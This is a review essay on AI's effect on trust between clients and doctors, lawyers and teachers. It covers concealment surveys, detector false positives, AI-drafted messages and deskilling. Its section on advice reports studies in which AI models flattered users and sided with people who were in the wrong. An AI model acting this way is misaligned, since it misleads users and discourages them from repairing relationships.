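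All of this evidence comes from lawyers, who notice the clients who argue. A client whose chatbot confirms the lawyer's advice may go home reassured and never mention it. Lawyers' accounts therefore overrepresent conflict, while a survey of satisfied AI users would underrepresent it. Nobody knows how often clients end up arguing or reassured. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) says that it isn't even known how often chatbots give legal advice.

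The evidence about whose advice people prefer is better. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) compared advice from ChatGPT with advice from UK lawyers on traffic, planning and property cases. In the first experiment, 100 people rated how willing they were to act on each piece of advice, on a scale from 1 to 9, and half of them knew who had written it. Those who didn't know were more willing to act on the AI's advice than on the lawyers'. In a later experiment, people could tell the two kinds of text apart better than chance, so the preference may not depend on mistaking the AI for a lawyer.

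This seems to conflict with the experiment on nurses, where people favoured the human. But Landrum and colleagues varied the label on the advice, while the legal experiment compared texts that different authors had written. People seem to favour advice that carries a human professional's name and also to like the way AI writes. A client at home with a lawyer's two-paragraph email and a chatbot's long, orderly reply is subject to both influences. The participants in the legal experiment had no case of their own and no lawyer they had known for years. Their willingness to act on the advice also does not show whether it was correct.

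### How many patients tell their doctor

A doctor can correct or explain an AI's answer only after hearing about it. Many of Ding and Wang's interviewees kept quiet about using AI and presented its suggestions as their own thoughts. One worried that the doctor would take the use of AI as distrust "and then treat me differently". Those who told their doctors generally reported a good response, with fuller explanations. But they may have had the most approachable doctors, so the patients who kept quiet were not necessarily wrong to expect a worse response.

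The highest reported rate of patients not telling their physician about their AI use comes from Poland. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) surveyed 1,044 adults, recruited mainly through Instagram. Of the 519 who had used AI before a medical visit, 82.5% answered "No" to the question "Did you tell your physician that you had used AI in this matter?" Some of them may have had no physician to tell, because the survey did not confirm that the visit took place, and 144 of the 519 said elsewhere that they had at some point given up a visit because of what an AI told them. But the share answering "No" was almost the same, 82.7%, among the 284 who said they had never skipped a visit for this reason.

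Respondents who answered "No" could give several reasons. Fear of a negative reaction was the most common (87.9%), followed by not wanting to undermine the physician's authority (72.7%). Only 30.4% said the physician hadn't asked. Wójcik and colleagues offered a fixed list of reasons, which may have prompted some respondents to cite fear, but the list also included "I did not consider it important", which only 29.2% chose.

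In *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Alateeq, Alruhaimi and colleagues (2026) found that 66.3% of 383 AI users in Saudi Arabia had not told their physician or another healthcare professional that they used it. Among those who had, just over half said the professional made no comment, 28% said they were warned against using AI, and 19% said they were encouraged to use it.

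Americans report more favourable reactions. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 adults how their doctor had reacted when they discussed AI information about symptoms. Most (58.2%) chose a collaborative reaction, such as "let's review this together", while 24.4% chose a neutral one, 5.7% a dismissive one and 2.7% a defensive one. But the question was worded as if everyone had had such a conversation. All 524 people answered it, and only 9.0% said that none of the answers fitted. Unless nearly all of them had discussed AI information with a doctor, many were describing how they imagined the conversation would go.

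Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors* reports that more than one in five US patients have hidden AI use from a doctor, and that nearly another quarter would. Zocdoc, which makes its money from booking appointments, commissioned the survey of 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthcare providers. It is unclear whether the fifth refers to all patients or only to those who use AI. This matters because just over a quarter had ever asked an AI a health question, so if the fifth refers to all patients, most of the users had hidden it.

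The surveys also measure different things. "Hiding" AI use is deliberate, while a patient who answers "No" to the Polish question may simply have talked about other things. Patients rarely tell a doctor which websites they have read, and few people would call that a breach of trust. The reasons respondents in Poland gave suggest that much of this silence is deliberate, but the true rate of concealment in real consultations is unknown.

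According to Zocdoc, 77% of providers feel positively about patients using AI for health, so patients' fears may be exaggerated. But 83% have had to correct misinformation from AI, and 63% say that doing so takes up more of the visit, so providers who approve of AI in a survey can still be frustrated when a patient brings its output to an appointment. Patients who trusted their provider were 17% more likely to disclose their use of AI, which again suggests that trust may come before openness.

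When patients don't mention using AI, their accounts can also be harder to interpret. Ding and Wang's interviewees said that AI taught them which symptoms were relevant and how to describe them. This can make an account clearer, but it might also lead a patient to stress whatever fits the AI's theory. A doctor who doesn't know about the AI could then take a textbook description as independent support for a diagnosis, when the AI's suggested diagnosis had partly shaped that description. None of these surveys measured whether this leads to mistakes. Doctors can also examine the patient and order tests, whereas a teacher marking an essay at home often has only the essay.

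### When an essay stops showing what the student knows

Before chatbots, a competent essay on the causes of the First World War was decent evidence that its author knew something about them. A student could copy an essay or hire someone to write it, but copying left a source that a teacher could find, and hiring someone cost money. A chatbot writes a new essay for free, so a teacher would now expect a good essay both from a student who understood the subject and from one who spent five minutes on it.

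Marking helps a teacher get to know students as well as grade them. It can show that a particular student confuses correlation with causation, or has stopped trying since the autumn. If a chatbot wrote the essay, the teacher loses this knowledge along with a fair basis for grades, and comments on mistakes the student didn't make. This harms the relationship separately from any loss of learning, and the harm can extend to students who never use AI. When an honest student's writing suddenly improves, the teacher may now ask where the improvement came from instead of praising it.

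Surveys from the United States suggest that suspicion spread quickly. In late 2023, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, surveyed middle and high school teachers, and about half agreed that generative AI had made them more distrustful of whether their students' work was the students' own. The question was about students' work in general, so the figure includes teachers with mild doubts as well as those who suspected particular students. It also depends on teachers remembering how trusting they used to be.

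*Hand in Hand* (2025) drew on surveys of about 1,000 high school students and 800 teachers. Half of the students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. The statement concerns AI in the classroom, which the teacher may have chosen, although the result is often quoted as evidence about trust. A student who spends a lesson with a tutoring program may feel less connected because the teacher talked less, and the survey question doesn't distinguish this from suspicion over homework. It is also easier to agree with a ready-made statement than to volunteer the complaint.

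### Detectors and the burden of proof

Many teachers have turned to AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. Many early detectors relied largely on how predictable a text's words were. Language models tend to choose likely words, so these detectors flagged texts full of them. People with a limited vocabulary also choose likely words, so the detectors could flag their writing too.

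*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) reports a test of seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI, and nearly all were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. After ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with richer vocabulary, the average share flagged fell to about 12%, so using AI could make a non-native speaker less likely to be suspected of using it.

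Detectors have improved since 2023. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found large differences between products. The best, Pangram, wrongly flagged almost no human-written passages of medium length or longer. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to the best current tools, but they still fairly describe what some students went through, and students rarely get to choose which detector their school buys.

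Even a low error rate produces many accusations if a school checks everything. Vanderbilt University said in 2023 that it had turned off Turnitin's detector partly for this reason. Turnitin put the detector's false positive rate at 1%. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin's software the year before, so the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

The chance that a flag is correct also depends on how many students cheat. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags 80 guilty students and nine innocent ones, so about one accusation in ten is false. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest essays, it accuses 45 innocent students, more than a third of everyone accused. In a class where hardly anyone cheats, most flags could be false even with a good detector, so the teacher has less reason to act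 on one.

Students accused of using AI have little evidence to dispute. With ordinary plagiarism, the teacher can put the copied source next to the essay, and the student can dispute the match. An AI detector gives only a score, so an innocent student has to show how they wrote the essay. In 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' work into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written it, although ChatGPT could not reliably identify its own writing. The instructor then withheld grades, the Washington Post reported. Time-stamped drafts in Google Docs helped clear at least one student. A student who had written the essay in one sitting, in a program that kept no history, would not have had that evidence.

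An accusation like this can do lasting damage even when the school withdraws it, because the student has learned that the teacher believed software over her. In philosophers' terms, the teacher stopped trusting her and started relying on a detector, and she may reasonably feel let down. Better detectors would make such accusations rarer, but they would not restore the essay's value as evidence of understanding, because a student can get the argument from a chatbot, write every sentence herself and pass any detector while understanding very little.

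### Assessments that don't depend on suspicion

Schools can also change the task so that teachers don't have to guess whether a student used AI. The simplest way is to watch students work, in handwritten exams or essays written in class. For work done at home, teachers can give a short oral exam, since a student who wrote an essay can usually explain it. At 15 minutes per student, a teacher with 120 students would need 30 hours for one round.

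Supervision restores the evidence of what students can do unaided, but it is a strange way to restore trust, since people turn to close monitoring when they have lost trust. Its advantage over AI detectors is that it treats all students alike, so none of them feels accused. A teacher who has seen a student's unaided work may also find it easier to accept that student's homework as their own.

Asking for drafts or a recording of the writing process falls in between. It protects honest students from false accusations, but it makes them collect evidence of their innocence in advance. A determined cheat can also fake the record by typing out a chatbot's essay slowly, with a few deliberate mistakes.

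The University of Sydney divides its assessments into two "lanes". In one, staff supervise students and control whether they can use AI. In the other, students may use AI freely, and the work is meant mainly to help them learn rather than to certify what they know. Students therefore have no reason to hide AI use in the open lane, and teachers have no reason to look for it.

Other institutions set a permitted level of AI use for each task. *The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) in action* (Furze, Perkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at British University Vietnam with levels from no AI to full AI use. Misconduct cases involving AI fell sharply, average attainment rose by 5.9%, and the module pass rate rose by a third.

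These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about trust. Cases of misconduct would fall even if nobody changed their behaviour, because the new rules permit some of what the old ones punished. Higher marks could come from better learning, easier tasks or better chatbots, and the pilot had no comparison group to distinguish these causes. A university could test whether such rules repair the relationship by introducing them in some courses, chosen at random, and not in others. It could then ask students whether they expect their teachers to believe them, and ask teachers how often they doubt work that turns out to be honest.

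## When AI writes the messages or advises on the other person

A patient can learn less about a doctor from a kind sentence in a reply if AI may have drafted it, just as a teacher can learn less about a student from an essay that a chatbot could have written.

People read an apology or a thank-you note partly for what it reveals about the sender, and better wording can't reveal more about a sender who didn't choose it. This problem doesn't arise when a doctor privately uses AI to read a scan, because a correct diagnosis is useful regardless of who or what made it.

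### Six dimensions of AI-mediated communication

In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020) define the term as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf. The definition covers autocorrect, Gmail's suggested replies, and filters that change a speaker's face during a video call. It excludes talking to assistants such as Siri, which don't represent another person, and algorithms that only choose which posts people see.

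They describe these systems along six dimensions, which the table applies to the replies that AI drafts for a doctor:

| Dimension | What it records | A drafted reply to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | How much the AI changes the message | A great deal, since it writes the whole draft |
| Media type | Text, audio or video | Text |
| Optimisation goal | What the AI's changes are for, such as making the sender seem trustworthy | Perhaps clarity or warmth |
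| Autonomy | How far the AI works without the sender's supervision | Low if the doctor edits the draft, high if the doctor sends it unread |
| Role orientation | Whether the AI works for the sender or the receiver | The sender |
| Synchronicity | Whether the exchange happens in real time | No |

The autonomy entry depends on the doctor as well as the software, so it could change between a quiet Monday morning and a late Friday afternoon. The dimensions don't cover whether the patient knows about the AI or what the message was meant to express.

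Hancock and colleagues considered how readers might respond as they learn that AI shapes messages. Readers might stop treating the wording as a clue to the writer, or they might still hold the writer responsible for it, just as they blame a person and not the spellchecker for a spelling mistake. The researchers left the question to future experiments.

### Suggested replies between strangers

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of the AI's wording from the effect of suspecting that a partner used AI. They paired 438 online workers to chat about a policy issue for about seven minutes, and randomly chose who could use Google's suggested replies, which are short, ready-made answers. Participants didn't know whether their partner had them.

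On average, suggestions made up 14.3% of the messages sent. Participants then rated their partners and guessed how often those partners had used suggestions. They rated partners who actually used more suggestions as more cooperative and felt closer to them. But the more they thought a partner had used suggestions, the lower they rated that partner.

Only the benefit of actual use is clearly causal. The suggestions were assigned at random, so the better ratings must have come from what those partners sent. Suspicion may not have caused the lower ratings, because someone who already finds a partner cold may conclude that the replies are canned. People were also poor at guessing who used the suggestions: the correlation between suspicion and actual use was 0.22, so actual use explained only about 5% of the variation in suspicion.

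It is less clear why the suggestions helped. They tended to be upbeat, which may have made the partner seem friendlier. But in a second experiment, with 291 pairs, conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than those without. Strangers chatting about policy also have little reason to wonder whether a cheerful reply reflects the sender's feelings.

Current tools can write whole messages, and people are bad at spotting those too. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) summarises six experiments by Jakesch and colleagues in which more than 4,600 participants could not reliably tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones. Suspicion can therefore harm people who wrote every word themselves, as it does honest students whose essays look too good.

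*Are you an AI?* (2026) studies clients in crisis counselling who suspected their counsellor was using AI. Counsellors who acknowledged the doubt and reassured the client had much better outcomes than those who avoided it. Better counsellors may be more likely to address such doubts, so the reassurance may not explain the whole difference.

### What an AI label does to an apology

In the experiment on suggested replies, participants had to guess about the AI. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) instead told some participants, in a note, that AI had helped write parts of a message. All participants imagined that a friend called John had sent them the message after a neighbourhood event. ChatGPT had written all the messages, so only the note differed.

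In the first study, 119 people rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to send such a message. Khadpe and colleagues divided the "warm" rating by the sum of the two. For example, ratings of 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one give a score of 0.8. A score of 0.5 means that the message doesn't indicate whether the sender is warm or cold.

John's apology scored 0.75 without the note and 0.50 with it. When he blamed the participant for the event's failure, the score was 0.39 without the note and 0.50 with it, but this increase was not statistically significant. The note therefore made the apology weaker evidence that John was warm, and perhaps made the blame weaker evidence that he was cold.

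A second study asked 280 people to rate John's warmth directly, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Message | No note | AI note |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The drops for thanks and apologies were statistically significant, but the small rises for bragging and blame were not. With about 35 people in each group, the study could have missed a small penalty for the unfriendly messages. Still, if people simply disliked AI, all four ratings should have fallen. John did seem less competent overall when the note appeared.

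A single category for "AI-drafted messages" would hide this difference. If the result carries over to medicine, telling patients that AI drafted a message would harm the doctor most when the message is an apology for a missed diagnosis, and very little when it is a reminder to book a blood test.

Researchers disagree about why the note matters. The review *Human 2.0?* links negative reactions mainly to the impression that the sender outsourced personal effort. But when Khadpe and colleagues asked people why John had used AI, half the reasons given were that he needed help finding the words, and less than a quarter were that he was lazy or short of time. Needing help is a kinder explanation, but it still leaves the reader unsure how strongly John felt.

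People who write with AI seem to make a similar distinction. Research summarised in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* found that they consider it acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people they are close to. A teacher's message to a parent falls between the two. The teacher speaks for the school and is accountable for what the message says, but a parent who reads that their shy child has made a friend also learns that the teacher pays attention to the child.

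### AI answers to patients' questions

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, measured the appeal of AI's wording and of a human professional's name in one experiment. They took 65 medical questions from a Reddit forum, each with one answer from a doctor and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 US participants read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer from 1 to 5. Ruben and colleagues randomly varied both who had really written it and who participants were told had written it:

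| Real author | Stated author | Empathy | Trust in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Doctor | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Doctor | Doctor | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Doctor | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 |

Participants trusted ChatGPT's answers 0.82 points more than doctors' answers, regardless of who they thought had written them. Labelling an answer as a doctor's raised trust by 0.36 points, less than half as much, regardless of who had actually written it. So participants trusted ChatGPT's answers more even when both kinds of answer were labelled correctly.

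Trained coders who didn't know who had written each answer found more reassurance and validation in ChatGPT's answers than in the doctors', and rated the doctors' answers as far more rushed. The doctors were answering strangers on a forum. A patient's own doctor might write more warmly, or might be just as rushed after a day of appointments.

The experiment also did not test the clinic's arrangement, in which the doctor reads an AI draft, perhaps changes it, and sends it. If a notice about the AI lowered trust as much as the chatbot label did, the reply would still do better than a rushed one from the doctor. The notice might lower trust less than the label did, because a doctor would have approved the text. Ruben and colleagues also counted only people who correctly remembered the stated author, but patients who skim past a notice may not react to it.

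The people who gave the highest ratings were mistaken about the author. A clinic that judged its drafting tool only by patient ratings would therefore have a reason not to tell patients about it, unless the law required a notice. People rated only the answer, so the ratings don't show what would happen to a patient's trust in her doctor if she later found out about the tool.

### CLEAR, a go-between for patients and clinicians

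CLEAR avoids some of this problem because it doesn't write in the doctor's voice. Gong and colleagues designed it for places where a doctor may see 40 to 80 patients a day, for five to seven minutes each. Patients use it to review instructions and draft questions, and the clinician gets a summary. On the dimensions above, it works for both the sender and the receiver.

The study that shaped CLEAR's design involved six clinicians and 20 patients, and the later user study involved eight clinicians and 20 patients. Patients found it easier to ask the AI questions that they thought were too basic or had already asked. They could work through the instructions at home and bring clearer questions to the clinician, who then had less preparation to do. For patients who saw a different clinician each time, the summaries reduced the need to retell their whole story. Participants generally felt that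 CLEAR supported their contact with each other and did not replace it.

These results are promising but rest on what a few people reported. Patients said they felt more confident about understanding their care, but they could feel that way without understanding it any better. Sparing patients the embarrassment of asking their doctor basic questions may also keep the doctor from realising that the explanation was confusing, unless the summary mentions it.

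Gong and colleagues worry about the summaries too, because whoever summarises a conversation also frames it. Suppose a patient writes that she skipped her tablets for a week because they made her dizzy at work, and that she is afraid of losing her job. The summary "dizziness, missed doses" would be accurate, but the doctor might change the drug without learning about the job. Later clinicians may treat the summary as the full record. If it did mention the job, they might learn something she had meant for only one doctor. Gong and colleagues recommend that such systems leave room for uncertainty and give patients control over what they share.

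Adding a third person makes sharing harder. *Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) describes a hypothetical 16-year-old, Alex, who has kidney disease and must eat less salt. His parent gets meal plans from a chatbot, but the plans don't suit the family's budget or Alex's school day. Alex eats chips with his friends and plays this down at home, and his doctor doesn't know about the chatbot.

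Chung and colleagues propose a single AI that Alex, his parent and the doctor would share, with a food log and summaries they could all see. The doctor might then learn that school lunches are the problem. But Alex's parent would also learn about the chips, and Alex might feel watched or stop logging what he eats. Chung and colleagues ask whether such systems would ease or worsen tension between people, but Alex's case is fictional and can't show which.

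### Advice that takes the user's side

AI can also affect a relationship without playing any part in the messages, by advising one person about the other. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of sycophantic advice, which flatters or agrees with the user too much.

Eleven AI models responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters in 51% of cases on average. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, so current models may do better or worse. The effects of flattery on people probably don't depend much on which model produces it.

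Cheng and colleagues tested those effects on 2,405 US participants in three experiments. In two, people imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that supported or criticised them.

Participants who got the flattering replies were more convinced that they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. Half of those who got flattering replies apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with three-quarters of those who got critical replies.

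The experiments had no neutral AI, because participants tended to take neutral replies as support. Criticism may therefore account for some of the difference, by making people more willing to apologise. It is also harder to say that flattery did harm in the real conflicts, because nobody had heard the other side and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. People trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it had about the same effect on their willingness to make up. A note about AI did change how the reader of John's apology saw him. Disclosure may therefore matter a lot for messages but do little to protect people from bad advice.

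Sorting AI by its position in a relationship also doesn't distinguish a flattering adviser from a critical one. In both cases, one person consults the AI in private and the other never sees the conversation, but the two advisers had different effects on whether people wanted to make up.

### What users say about AI advice

People who ask AI for this kind of advice often see the AI as neutral. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had used AI to decide how to handle other people. Many said that friends and family automatically took their side, and that they went to AI for an objective view. Their impression is weak evidence that the advice was objective, because participants in the flattery experiments often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". Flattery also had a stronger effect on those who saw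 its source as more objective.

Still, several interviewees said the AI had suggested sympathetic explanations for the other person's behavior. Coco had lost all her money in a scam, and her parents' reaction felt like blame. The AI suggested they were probably worried about her. When she later explained her feelings to them, they were understanding, and she now tells them more. Richard, who is blind, thought his parents had kept him from his grandfather's funeral because he was a burden. The AI suggested they were worried about his grief and his safety in a crowd, and he became more willing to talk to them.

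The AI was guessing in both cases because it had only one person's account. A generous guess can start a conversation in which the other person confirms or corrects it, as Coco's parents had the chance to do. But such a guess could also persuade someone to excuse treatment they should object to. A few interviewees worried that AI's tendency to avoid conflict might hide deeper problems.

About half of the interviewees said AI had little or no effect on their relationships, and the other half said it had helped. Those who said it had helped tended to use it less over time, often because they felt they had learned to handle such situations themselves. Wan and Hwang recruited people who had chosen to ask AI for advice, and didn't interview the parents, partners and friends the advice was about. This probably makes the advice look more helpful than it is.

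Most of the interviewees also said that they would take another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. Kelly nearly cried when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. A few thought using AI this way was insincere, and one called it "a perfunctory act". These reactions are warmer than those in the experiments on labelled messages, perhaps partly because all of the interviewees used AI themselves and partly because they were thinking mainly of advice. Kelly's mother could ask for advice and still mean everything she said. In close relationships, the interviewees generally wanted ideas from AI but preferred to choose their own words.

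In *Who Guides Whom?*, the study of families in Bangladesh, the mother who asked ChatGPT about her son's behaviour at school also asks it how to respond to hurtful Facebook messages and whether her own thoughts are correct. A model that tends to agree with her would be a poor check on her replies or her thoughts.

Another mother in the study set up her children's AI to answer critically instead of agreeing with everything. She also told it to sound professional rather than friendly, because she worried about emotional dependence. For conflicts with other people, the experiments by Cheng and colleagues support her request for criticism more than her request about tone. Flattery made people about as unwilling to apologise whether the AI sounded warm or like a machine.

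## When AI replaces human contact or skill: changes in dependence

The mother in Bangladesh who made her children's AI sound less friendly worried that they would come to need it. A person can use AI heavily without depending on it if, for example, a colleague could help just as easily. The most direct test of dependence is to take the AI away and see how people manage, and researchers have done this with chatbot users, doctors and schoolchildren.

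Before AI, clients depended on professionals for knowledge and skill they lacked. AI can change who depends on whom in three ways:

| Change | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| The client asks the AI instead | The client depends on the professional | The client depends on the AI for answers, and on the professional for what it can't do, such as operate |
| The professional loses skill | The client depends on the professional's skill | The client depends on the professional, who depends on the AI |
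| The learner loses practice | The student depends on a teacher until able to work alone | The student still needs the AI when the course is over |

In each case, somebody also comes to depend on the company that provides the AI.

### Chatbots and time with other people

The best-known experiment on whether chatbots replace human contact comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic they chose.

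People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after adjusting for their starting levels of both. The coefficients were small, at 0.03 for loneliness and −0.05 for socialising. Participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the long chats and the loneliness. Average socialising also fell slightly over the four weeks, but no group went without a chatbot, so either the AI or the time of year could have caused the drop.

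Later experiments compared chatbots with other activities or with each other, and mostly found that a few weeks of use had little effect on people's social lives. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent three weeks either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on the loneliness or human relationships of the 183 participants, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

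In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks, and randomly varied how much relationship-seeking behavior it showed. The more relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, but had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimated effect on that measure was 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range of −0.02 to 0.10, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

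A chatbot may still be a poor substitute for human company. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 new university students each spent two weeks either texting a student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing a one-sentence journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, but it didn't make anyone lonelier.

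Flattery from an AI may change how people feel about their friends before it changes how often they see them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults, most of whom discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI. People with the flattering AI were less satisfied with their contact with others than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

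Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 US adults to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Compared with one day, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and increased how often people saw others in person by 0.18 standard deviations. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the ban ended. Time spent working did not change detectably.

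These effects are small and self-reported, and the participants knew what they had given up. All of them had agreed to go without AI for $40 a week, so people who felt unable to cope without it probably did not sign up. More of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%), and about a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group broke the rules. Still, this is the best evidence that everyday use of AI takes the place of other people, because the researchers randomised access to AI.

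When participants described how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned asking people for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. These users had replaced people with AI for those tasks but had not come to depend on it, because other people could still help.

Taking a chatbot away may have more effect than adding one because people who talk to an AI for a few minutes a day on a researcher's instructions don't yet rely on it much. Zhao and colleagues found that when people stopped using ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those with older accounts than among newer users. The benefit didn't depend on how much time people had spent on the chatbot each day, which is another reason to doubt that long chats caused the loneliness in the experiment by Fang and colleagues.

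The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. Those who were more involved with their companions at the second survey spent less time with people in person. But that survey measured both at the same time, so people may have turned to the companion because they were already alone.

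### Fewer appointments, or less reliance on the doctor

These findings apply only partly to consulting professionals. A chatbot is quicker and cheaper to ask than a doctor or lawyer, just as it is easier to ask than a colleague, so people could similarly take small questions to it instead. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 592 people, one conversation with a flattering AI left participants feeling more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough. Someone who feels that way about a medical or legal problem may not book an appointment.

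People see professionals far less often than they see friends, and for different reasons. Someone who skips a chat with a colleague can have one the next day, but a patient who skips her only appointment of the year may miss an examination that no chatbot can perform, a loss that loneliness scores do not measure.

In the Gallup survey of late 2025, 84% of people who had recently asked AI about their health still saw a professional, and 14% said that AI had led them to skip a provider they would otherwise have seen, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports much higher rates of not following up with a professional, at 42% of people who asked AI about their physical health and 58% of those who asked about their mental health.

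Someone who asks a chatbot about a cold, and never meant to see a doctor, counts towards KFF's figure but not Gallup's. Gallup's 14% is therefore the better estimate of displacement, although it relies on people knowing what they would have done without AI. Skipping a visit was not always a loss for the patient. In the Gallup survey, 19% said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, while 11% said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe.

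Patients can also rely on the doctor less even when they keep their appointments. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran an experiment in which some patients had access to a chatbot that routinely warned them against medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, and readily recommended tests. These patients received fewer prescriptions and more tests than the others, and were less satisfied and less likely to follow the doctor's instructions.

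The effects were stronger with physicians who were receptive to what patients said. The physicians did not change their practice in any lasting way, so the AI affected only how they treated the patients who used it.

The researchers don't try to determine whether patients were better off overall. Patients would benefit from fewer needless antibiotics but not from more needless tests. They still needed the doctor for any treatment, but which treatment they got now depended partly on how cautious a developer had decided to make its chatbot.

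### Doctors without the AI they are used to

If a doctor loses skill by relying on AI, the patient may not notice until the AI is unavailable. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

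A Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, examined how doctors who had got used to AI performed without it. According to The Hospitalist, four centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. Before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, a drop of about a fifth.

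This result is weaker than the random assignment makes it look. Randomization made the later patients with AI comparable to those without it, but the drop is between earlier and later patients, all without AI. The mix of patients or the doctors' workload could have changed in between, and the study had no group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention when the AI was off. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

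Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they had it, and after it was gone. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
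|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but did not keep a clear advantage without it. Adjusted for differences between patients, their results at the end were almost the same as at the start. They seem to have relied on the AI without learning much from it.

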